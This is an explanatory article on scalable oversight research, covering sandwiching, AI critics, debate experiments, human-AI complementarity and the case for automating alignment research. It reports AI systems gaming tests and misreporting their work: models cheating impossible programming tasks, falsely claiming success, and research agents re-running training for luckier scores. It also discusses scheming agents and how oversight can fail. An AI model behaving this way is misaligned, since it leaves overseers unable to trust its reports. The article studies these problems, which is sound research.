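Hindsight worked well in the shopping experiment because the result was easy to check and the chatbot couldn't change it after the customer had bought something. It also works better for decisions made often enough for luck to even out. Routine contracts might meet these conditions if a court or the other party reports the disputes. A single merger doesn't because it happens only once, and a program that the AI has tested with its own tests doesn't because the AI can influence the result.

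An overseer can still learn from results without using them to reward the AI. Suppose they give each of 100 clauses in old contracts a 10% chance of having caused a dispute, then learn that 30 did. The overseer now knows that they underestimate this risk, and can correct for it before judging the AI's next contract. If people wrote the old contracts before the AI existed, the AI can't have staged any of those disputes. But the correction may not carry over to kinds of clauses that no person has ever written.

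## How close have assisted judges come to experts?

An overseer can learn from old contracts because somebody recorded which clauses caused disputes. Researchers who test assisted judges also need something to mark against. They use an answer key, a set of correct answers that they already trust, and compare three scores:

share of the gap closed = (assisted score − unassisted score) / (expert score − unassisted score)

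If a person scores 50% alone and 70% with help, and an expert scores 90%, the help has closed half the gap.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight methods on tasks where an AI model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. This design is known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between theirs. Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, but also outdated studies and uninformed posts on social media. The experiment would go like this:

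1. People with no medical training try to get sound advice from the model, without asking a doctor or consulting medical books.
2. They stop when they are convinced that the model's answers are reliable.
3. Doctors, who have taken no part until then, mark the answers.
4. If the answers fall short, the researchers change the method and start again.

The untrained people can't be certain that any of their decisions are right, and everyone may be in the same position with more capable AI. Here, the doctors can catch mistakes before anyone acts on them, but the aim is a method that works on the first attempt, without experts to check the result.

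Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version in 2022. Their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Another answered questions about short stories from a dataset called QuALITY. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and 100 without help.

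| Who answered | MMLU exam questions | QuALITY stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For one person, the model's help closed 55% of the gap on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. Assisted people also beat the model by about ten points, so they must have done more than copy its answers.

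Their notes explain how they did this. On the exam questions, they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions and single facts before asking about the whole question, which one participant said helped them "not get primed into believing false answers". They also asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between to expose inconsistencies. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up in the text. They mostly used the model to find evidence and judged the answers themselves.

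The help also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, slightly more than it raised their accuracy. When the four people's combined confidence was at its maximum of 99%, they were right only 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the stories. Some had accepted plausible but false claims because they didn't know enough to doubt them.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The researchers excluded one of the five people in each group for doing too well without help. One scored 84% on the exams and the other 89% on the stories, so neither lacked what the model could supply. Excluding them makes it harder to notice cases where assistance doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer never would, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second half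 of the assisted questions.

The expert scores are rough too. The 90% for MMLU is an estimate of how a committee of experts would score, and the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people whose only advantage over the judges was that they could read the stories for as long as they liked.

### Critics and planted flaws

Researchers can test a critic without an expert by planting a flaw themselves. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had paid workers write summaries of an aspect of a text, some with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Other workers listed every criticism they could think of, alone or after seeing eight criticisms from an AI model, which they could adopt or edit.

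The judges found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the AI's criticisms. The person who planted the flaw would score 100%, so the criticisms closed about a quarter of the gap, and the judges still missed more than half of the flaws.

Offering people eight criticisms doesn't seem to have tempted them much into accepting bad ones. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 73% of the unassisted workers' criticisms valid, and 71% of the assisted workers'. With assistance, the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

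Saunders and colleagues also compared how often their models could detect a flawed answer with how often they could explain the flaw to a person. They found no clear sign that the gap shrank as models got larger. A critic model may therefore contain useful information that never reaches the overseer, as in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applied the test to computer programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and compared critiques of the altered code. They recorded whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI critic outperformed individual people, but that people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

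In 2022, the critic had helped people find flaws they would have missed. By 2024, it was less clear what the people were adding.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

The experiments on debate seem to contradict each other. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument for each of two answers about a story they hadn't read in full. The arguments didn't make them more accurate, but short, hand-picked extracts from the story did. A second experiment added a round of counter-arguments and again found no benefit.

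Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). People who had the story debated in front of judges who didn't, and could show them quotations from it. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer and takes the judge's questions. The adviser was defending the wrong answer half the time.

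*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges who couldn't read the story scored 60% with no help and 88% after a debate. Weaker AI models acting as judges scored 48% and 76%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also used weaker AI judges and extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and images.

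The table lists these experiments alongside the ones on critics. The 94% is the untimed readers' rounded score on QuALITY. The debate experiments used harder-than-average questions from that dataset, so the true ceiling may be a little lower.

| Experiment | Judge | Handicap | Baseline | With help | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Paid workers | Hard-to-detect flaw in a summary | 27% of planted flaws | 45% | 100% (whoever planted it) |
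| *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* | Paid contractors | Subtle bug in a program | Worse than the critic alone | No better than the critic alone | – |
| Parrish and colleagues | People | Hadn't read the whole story | – | No improvement | 94% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Couldn't read the story | 74% (consultancy) | 84% | 94% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Couldn't read the story | 60% (no help) | 88% | 94% |
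| Khan and colleagues | Weaker AI models | Couldn't read the story | 48% (no help) | 76% | 94% |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weaker AI models | Varied with the task | – | Mixed when the judge lacked no text | – |

On these figures, debate closed more than four fifths of the gap for Khan and colleagues' human judges, far more than the critic did for Saunders and colleagues' workers. But Khan and colleagues had created most of their gap by not letting the judges read the story.

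Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the captain in a story knew the ship had a leak. The one arguing that the captain knew quotes a line in which the captain inspects the hull and swears. That line gives a decisive fact to a judge who hasn't read the story, but a judge who has read it carefully already knows the fact and gains only the argument about it. Jain and colleagues likewise conclude from the research as a whole that debate has helped when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, and has brought little benefit otherwise, even with more rounds.

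Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that Michael and colleagues found many of their judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. One would expect this from a consultant assigned to defend a wrong answer, as half of them were. If an adviser were right 90% of the time, a judge who always agreed would score 90%, and debate would have much less room to improve on that.

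A real overseer can be in either situation. A manager who has no time to read a 3,000-page contract resembles the judge without the story, so these results are encouraging in that case. The engineer who reads the penalty clause and sees nothing wrong with it has the text but lacks the legal knowledge to assess it. Far fewer experiments test this second case, and their results are less consistent.

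*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' opinions before and after an intervention. Consultancy barely changed accuracy, which was 51% before and 49% after. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a fall that could be due to chance. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) had AI judges check research for deliberately hidden flaws and found that debate added little or nothing to a judge working alone.

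### When is the pair better than either alone?

An AI now often judges better than the person it assists, so its help can raise that person's score a lot and still leave it below what the AI would have scored alone. Comparing assisted people with unassisted ones, which made sense when people were the better judges, does not reveal this shortfall. Researchers therefore look for complementarity, where a human and an AI together judge better than either does alone.

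Complementarity between a human and an AI depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose a reviewer and an AI each judge 80 of 100 contracts correctly. If they are wrong about the same 20, combining their verdicts gains nothing. If they are never wrong about the same contract, someone who always knew which of them to believe could get all 100 right.

Shi and colleagues put this into formulas. Let Ω be the share of cases in which only the human is right, and R the share in which only the AI is right. A perfect chooser, who picks the correct verdict whenever there is one, then achieves:

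- accuracy of the perfect chooser = AI's accuracy + Ω
- gain over the better of the two = the smaller of Ω and R

Real choosers do much worse than this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), pooled 106 experiments and found that humans and AI working together performed worse, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when that was the human, and to fall short of it when that was the AI.

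That is a problem for oversight, which matters most when the AI is more capable than the person. Results vary widely around the average, and many of the experiments involve narrow prediction tasks with simple AI systems. Still, the finding means that putting a person in charge of a good AI's verdicts can make those verdicts worse. There are exceptions, such as Bowman and colleagues' participants, who did better than their model, and two recent studies looked for more in tasks closer to real oversight.

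### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues asked people to decide whether 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users were accurate. The answer key was the majority verdict of three raters whom Google had trained in fact-checking.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence score.

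The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online averaged 75.1% without assistance. A majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence was correct 80.6% of the time.

But the AI knew fairly well when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest. The improvement follows from two numbers:

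280 / 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

That raised the total from 87.7% to 89.3%, which is a small but real case of complementarity.

### Evidence without a verdict

People then got help with the 280 hard sentences from the same AI. This looks unpromising, because the AI had just done worse than they had. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of the help on separate groups, each version showing different parts of the AI's work.

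The results depend on whether the AI's own verdict was right. The table shows individual raters' average accuracy. The 45% is derived from the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy, and was not itself published.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
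| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw everything did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. They over-relied on the AI, which led them away from correct judgements they would have reached on their own. This happened even though the display carried warnings in several places that the information could be misleading. In a further test, offering a bonus for accuracy didn't prevent it either.

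Search results and quotations were the only form of help that raised accuracy significantly. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. An AI that reaches the wrong verdict may still have found the right web page, and a person who sees only the page can draw a different conclusion from it. Bowman and colleagues' participants had used much the same approach when they asked for quotations and looked them up.

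In one version, people saw two AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it wasn't, much like a single-round debate. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly lower than with no help, though the difference could be due to chance. People didn't over-rely on these arguments and may simply have ignored them. This was a weak test of debate because the display had twice as much text as any other and nobody had trained the AI to argue for both sides.

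When several raters judged each sentence with the help of quotations, their majority verdict scored 84.5% on the 280 sentences. Using those verdicts in place of the AI's raised the overall score to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people judged without assistance.

The quotations may not account for all of the improvement. People from earlier rounds could join this one, and practice alone turned out to make a large difference. In a later round, unassisted individuals averaged 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Combining the AI's judgements with those of these practised, unassisted people gave 90.3%. By then, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and a version that included the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably makes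 the result slightly better than it would be on new sentences.

Still, the combination disagreed with the trained fact-checkers on about one sentence in 11, compared with one in four for unassisted individuals. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the fact-checkers' own mistakes.

### 416 raters and eight kinds of task

A system that works for fact-checking might fail at spotting a lie. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a much broader test, with 3,957 questions from eight datasets and 35,613 judgements by 416 people. The tasks included deciding whether a chatbot was lying, whether an AI agent had secretly sabotaged its work, whether a plan was safe, and whether statements about different cultures were true.

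The researchers kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a pair can't gain much if one member is almost always right. The AI's scores are therefore lower than they would be on a typical sample of today's tasks. They excluded several attractive datasets that the model had nearly mastered, including one about backdoors in programs, on which it scored 95.8%.

Three people answered each question without help, and the most common answer counted as theirs. The human groups were right 62.5% of the time. Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, was right 65.3% of the time. Those two figures and the 12.7% of questions on which only the humans were right are enough to fill in the rest:

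| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect chooser would score 78.0%, 12.7 points better than the AI alone (65.3%), but would still fail on the 22% of questions that both got wrong.

The overlap in their mistakes lowers the accuracy that choosing between their answers could reach. If the humans' mistakes were independent of the AI's, both would be wrong on only 0.375 × 0.347 = 13% of the questions. The humans would be right and the AI wrong on 21.7%, and a perfect chooser would score 87%. Human and AI mistakes can't be fully independent, because some questions are hard for everybody. But people's errors overlapped less with those of either Sonnet or Google's Gemini than the two AIs' errors overlapped with each other. On the questions held back for testing,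 a perfect chooser would have scored 78 to 79% with a human group and one of the AIs, and 75% with the two AIs. A second model therefore can't fully replace a person, even a person who is no more accurate than the model.

### Help that spreads the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each, in random order and with no indication of which it rated best. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, completed those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person.

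Overall accuracy hardly moved. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But the averages conceal a large change in which questions people got right. These are the results for suggested answers:

| | No help | Suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy when Sonnet is right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Human accuracy when Sonnet is wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Human accuracy overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |
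| Accuracy of a perfect chooser | 78.0% | 72.4% |

The last row follows from the formula. Sonnet is wrong on 34.7% of the questions, and people now correct only 20.6% of those mistakes, so Ω falls from 12.7% to 7.1%. The subtasks had a similar effect. Human accuracy on Gemini's mistakes fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, a drop hidden by a modest rise in overall accuracy.

Better answers help an overseer only where the AI is wrong, because agreeing with an AI that is already right adds nothing to its verdict. People with assistance caught fewer of the AI's mistakes than people without it. Unassisted groups judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% for groups given suggested answers and 84.9% for groups given subtasks.

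When Sonnet favoured a wrong answer but also suggested the right one, people seldom chose the right one. On the questions about lying, they did so only 11% of the time, even though the screen didn't show which answer Sonnet favoured. On the questions about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so most people were reviewing finished work instead of supplying missing parts.

Splitting a question into subtasks can also leave out what the question was meant to find out. According to Shi and colleagues, the earlier study *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks covered what a conversation was about but left out whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. Iterated amplification also splits questions into parts, so it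 could fail in the same way.

These comparisons are observational. The assisted and unassisted groups took part in separate studies, and the researchers can't show that they assigned people at random, so one group may have been more careful to begin with. The assistants also had no web search, while the AI answers used for comparison were produced with it on two of the datasets. That could explain some of the worst results, such as a 26-point fall on one set of factual questions with suggested answers. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. But human accuracy on the AI's mistakes fell by about 15 points with both kinds of help, and Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate experiment when they showed people the AI's verdict and reasoning.

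The study also shows how easily such experiments can go wrong. At first, the unassisted groups on one dataset had about seven people per question and the assisted groups about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so assistance looked worse than it was. On another dataset, software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, which made one kind of assistance look better than it was. The researchers found and corrected both problems.

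### Choosing whom to believe

Knowing when to believe the humans would have produced a gain of 12.7 points without any assistance. Shi and colleagues tested many automatic rules for deciding this, most of them based on how confident each side was, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using either the human group or the AI throughout, whichever was better.

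The rules failed because confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, choosing the more confident one would find the right answer 73% of the time. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for the human groups, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The groups' confidence was measured by agreement among their three members. People with subtasks were also more confident, so the rules chose their answers more often, including some of the mistakes they had picked up from the AI.

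The Google DeepMind team had more success with a similar rule. It was working on a single task, with an AI trained for that task, and used dozens of runs per sentence to measure the AI's confidence. An overseer who handles a lot of one kind of work could probably arrange the same, but one who faces a new kind of question every day would have to rely on the weaker signals.

Even a reliable measure of confidence misses the mistakes an AI makes with high confidence. The fact-checking AI was wrong about roughly 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 sent to people. The other 125 or so were never reviewed, so overall accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5% even if every rater had been perfect.

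Shi and colleagues suggest two remedies, showing people evidence instead of answers and collecting their verdicts before they see any advice. They want researchers to test both on mistakes that the AI makes confidently. Developers could also send people a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts. In the fact-checking experiment, a 5% sample would have contained about 82 sentences and six mistakes. Checking it would have corrected few of the AI's mistakes, but might have been enough to show that its confidence was unreliable.

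## Can an amplified overseer decide what experts cannot settle?

Researchers can mark an assisted judge only if they have an answer key, and many of the decisions an overseer will face don't have one. There are three kinds:

- Events will settle some decisions later. A client has to decide this week whether to sign a ten-year supply contract at a fixed price. In ten years, anyone will be able to look up whether the market price would have been cheaper.
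- On other decisions, today's experts disagree. A laboratory has to decide whether a proposed method for aligning AI (making it reliably do what people want) is sound enough to use on its next model. Irving and Yudkowsky, for example, disagree about how much scalable oversight can achieve.
- On questions of value, people may also dispute what it means to be right. A government has to decide how much to spend on protecting people from nuclear waste a thousand years from now, when the same money could save lives today. Some philosophers think there is a correct answer to how much future people matter, and others think it depends on our own attitudes. No later event will show who is right.

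An overseer who forecasts contract prices can build up a track record. Building one is much harder for an overseer who judges alignment methods, a task that combines all three difficulties. Experts disagree about the methods, and the choice between them depends partly on what people should want from an AI. People could find out whether a method works, but only by deploying the AI and waiting to see what it does. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how direct such feedback is and how safe it is to collect. A test on a small model is safe but indirect. Putting a very capable AI in charge of a power grid would be a direct test, but people might discover too late that the method had failed.

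### Errors that reviewers miss

Some developers hope that AI agents will do most alignment research. Agent 1 would help people study Agent 2 and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the developers would deploy Agent 2, which would help them study Agent 3. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute that Irving co-wrote, argues that this plan could fail disastrously even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

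They distinguish crisp tasks, such as checking a proof, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can't define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they recognise one reliably. The trouble comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The argument then runs:

1. Nobody can safely give a very capable AI the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.
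2. Someone has to judge what those results imply about the capable AI, and people make systematic mistakes in such judgements.
3. Agents that learn from human approval will make the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss.
4. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. In alignment research, the experiment that exposes one may be the deployment of a dangerous AI.
5. So the research could convince everyone that a dangerous AI is safe, although nobody intended to mislead them.

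Human researchers make systematic mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. But Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot, partly because they may not resemble human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. Few reviewers would look for this mistake, because few human researchers would make it. Agents also produce far more work for people to review.

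Today's models make mistakes of this general kind. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They propose experiments to measure how many careful reviewers would miss, but report no results of their own, so the size of the problem is unknown.

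### Ten papers that share an assumption

Research can also mislead when every paper is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. The conclusion depends heavily on whether the papers could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose a developer starts with a 50% estimate that the agent is scheming, and each of the ten papers' results is twice as likely if the agent isn't. If the papers are independent, the results together are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely if the agent isn't scheming, and the estimate falls to about 0.1%.

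Now say that all ten rely on one theory of how AI models behave, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the results would look just as reassuring for a scheming agent. The results are then only about five times as likely if the agent isn't scheming:

1 / (0.8 / 1,024 + 0.2) ≈ 5

The estimate falls only to about 17%, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

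The usual oversight methods don't solve this problem. Debate narrows a disagreement down to one step that a person can check, but here no single step is wrong, and the overseer has to judge how ten uncertain results depend on one another. If the work is split into sub-questions, some are still hard, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about a large one. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

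An agent could instead select the few most important papers for people to read closely. Fewer papers have fewer hidden connections, but people then have to trust the agent's selection.

### Carlsmith's case for automation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), partly because he aims only for AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and leaves superhuman research for later. If people could eventually solve the problem without AI, they must be able to recognise good research.

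He sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

| Type of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Reducing how often a model flatters users |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether a model hides its goals during training |
| Conceptual research | People think and argue about it | Deciding whether a safety plan covers every serious danger |

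People have a good record of evaluating normal science, which includes much alignment research, but a much worse one in philosophy and long-range forecasting, where disagreements can last for centuries. Carlsmith therefore suggests automating experimental alignment research first, then using that automated research to find out which oversight methods work for conceptual research.

He also points out that an overseer can evaluate how someone produced an answer as well as the answer itself. A detective may believe Bob's detailed alibi because Bob probably couldn't invent so many consistent details. The same alibi from a superintelligent AI would prove little. If an AI isn't scheming, developers could train it on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones they can still mark, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't mark. This assumes the AI behaves the same when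 nobody can check its answers.

A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science also depends on conceptual judgement. The commenter had found two figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb a neurotransmitter (a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells), about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating either experiment would confirm its figure, but the commenter thinks the shorter figure is how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between the cells. A scientist would realise this only by questioning what the experiment measures.

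Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this explanation, experiments can test it. But the commenter pointed out that an overseer also needs to know whether a paper is missing anything important. The overseer can usually check a gap that an AI names, but can't check an AI's reply that the paper looks fine.

Carlsmith expects companies to work hard on such problems, because they affect any attempt to automate science. But he accepts that the stakes differ. A mistake in a safety assessment may leave nobody able to try again, whereas a mistake in AI capabilities research may waste a training run.

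Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that conceptual research is hard to oversee. They differ more over how cleanly developers can separate it from experimental work. Bowkis and colleagues note that even an automated search for bad behaviour requires many judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model does. Carlsmith himself says that somebody has to combine the experiments into an overall judgement of risk, which is partly conceptual. If that judgement is wrong, good experiments may only make people more confident in it.

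### What automated researchers can already do

AI agents can already do useful alignment research where a benchmark exists. In April 2026, Anthropic tested them on a task in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, and the student should reach its full ability despite its teacher's mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days closing 23% of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's potential. A team of Claude agents raised this to 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement disappeared in production.

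In a broader study that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten problems, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). For each problem, five agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden.

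On all ten problems, the agents' top method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for a single benchmark didn't improve performance on other tests.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores per problem, so it was partly luck. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent had re-run the same training to try for a luckier score.

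The results also show how a benchmark can leave a harm undetected. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Yet the score for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The check missed these drops because it had so few test questions that it could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say this openly, but someone who saw only that the methods had passed would not have known that the scores fell.

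This study used benchmarks to judge the agents' work, so people had already decided what counts as deception, which tests measure it and how many tests are enough. No benchmark can settle whether those choices were right, or whether a fix will last when a much more capable AI works unsupervised for months. Some dangerous behaviours may also be so new that nobody has written a test for them. Chen and colleagues therefore warn, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The agents' results are strong evidence for Carlsmith's view that AI can do experimental alignment research, but whoever chooses the tests must still make the harder judgements.

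### Debating ethics before a biased judge

An answer key is even harder to find for ethical decisions. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that if developers had a source of correct answers, they would train the AI on it directly and wouldn't need debate. Without such a source, they can't measure whether debate has produced the right answer.

Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to listen may correct the bias once a debater points it out, but one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will reward whichever debater confirms it, and after enough training the debaters will be very good at doing so. Debate may improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the verdicts of those below it. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, and don't know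 which side of the threshold most people are on.

Adding more judges can also make the verdict more or less accurate. If each of 101 independent judges is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but this falls to about 16% if each judge is right only 45% of the time. Without an answer key, the developers don't know whether the judges they have hired are right more or less than half the time.

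Researchers can still test for some biases. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés with either white-sounding or African American-sounding names, and the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggest having judges assess such résumés after a short debate. Nobody knows which applicants the employer ought to hire, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter, so a judge whose verdict changes with the name is biased. A judge who passes this test may still choose the wrong applicants for other reasons.

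A fair judge can also misunderstand the question. In an informal debate about an unproved claim in computer science, the judge sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding that the honest debater never noticed. The organisers then let the judge in another debate ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged that debate picked the honest side. Two debates are weak evidence, but the problem could be worse in ethics, where two people may use a word such as "harm" differently without realising it.

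Irving and Askell don't expect perfect reflection to remove every disagreement. They would count an AI as aligned if it recognised which questions were unsettled and chose actions that were reasonable however those questions were answered. If it found no such action, it could wait and ask people to deliberate further. Developers could also stop an AI from answering certain questions.

Waiting is often sensible, but it has consequences of its own. If the government postpones its decision about nuclear waste, the waste stays where it is. Some decisions also can't wait. Irving and Askell give the example of a driver whose brakes have failed and who must immediately swerve left or right. They hope that long-term decisions about AI will usually allow more time.

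### Wei Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

Some philosophical questions may be too important to leave open. Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many of them right. He lists five ways this could happen:

1. People solve the important problems first and program the answers into AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build AI that can do it. Dai calls this solving metaphilosophy.
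3. AI learns to do philosophy from people, or uses simulations of people.
4. Humanity halts technological progress before settling space, and reflects for thousands or millions of years.
5. AI stays under its users' control, and enough of those users care about philosophy to work out the answers eventually.

Each route looks fragile to him, because competition, poor coordination or human weakness could block it.

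A commenter called Shmi replied that lists claiming to cover every possible route often show a lack of imagination. Shmi argued that physicists built a very precise theory of light and matter although its mathematics is still inconsistent, so AI researchers may also succeed without solving every philosophical problem. Dai answered that he had never claimed his list was complete, but that if every plausible route he can think of is difficult, that is still some evidence that the problem is hard.

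Another commenter, William_S, asked whether a fairly good future requires so much philosophy, since our descendants might live happily without ever settling the deepest questions. Dai agreed that humanity might get lucky in this way, but didn't think it should rely on that.

In his reply, Rohin Shah was most hopeful about the fifth route, because careful overseers could use AI to help with the philosophy. If they worried that the AI's questions might distort their values, they could work with it on a theory of how values become distorted before taking up the risky questions.

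Dai objected that working out such a theory is itself a philosophical problem. AI may also be better at producing persuasive arguments than at telling good arguments from bad ones, and market demand may lead companies to improve its technical abilities before its philosophical ones. Shah suspected the reverse, because people are only just capable of philosophy and AI may have more room to improve on them there than in technology. He called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong.

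If Dai is right, amplification could make an overseer much better at judging computer code but only slightly better at judging the purpose the code serves. Carlsmith has since found frontier models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, which is encouraging. But an overseer who can't tell a good philosophical argument from a merely persuasive one would struggle to evaluate an AI's philosophy.

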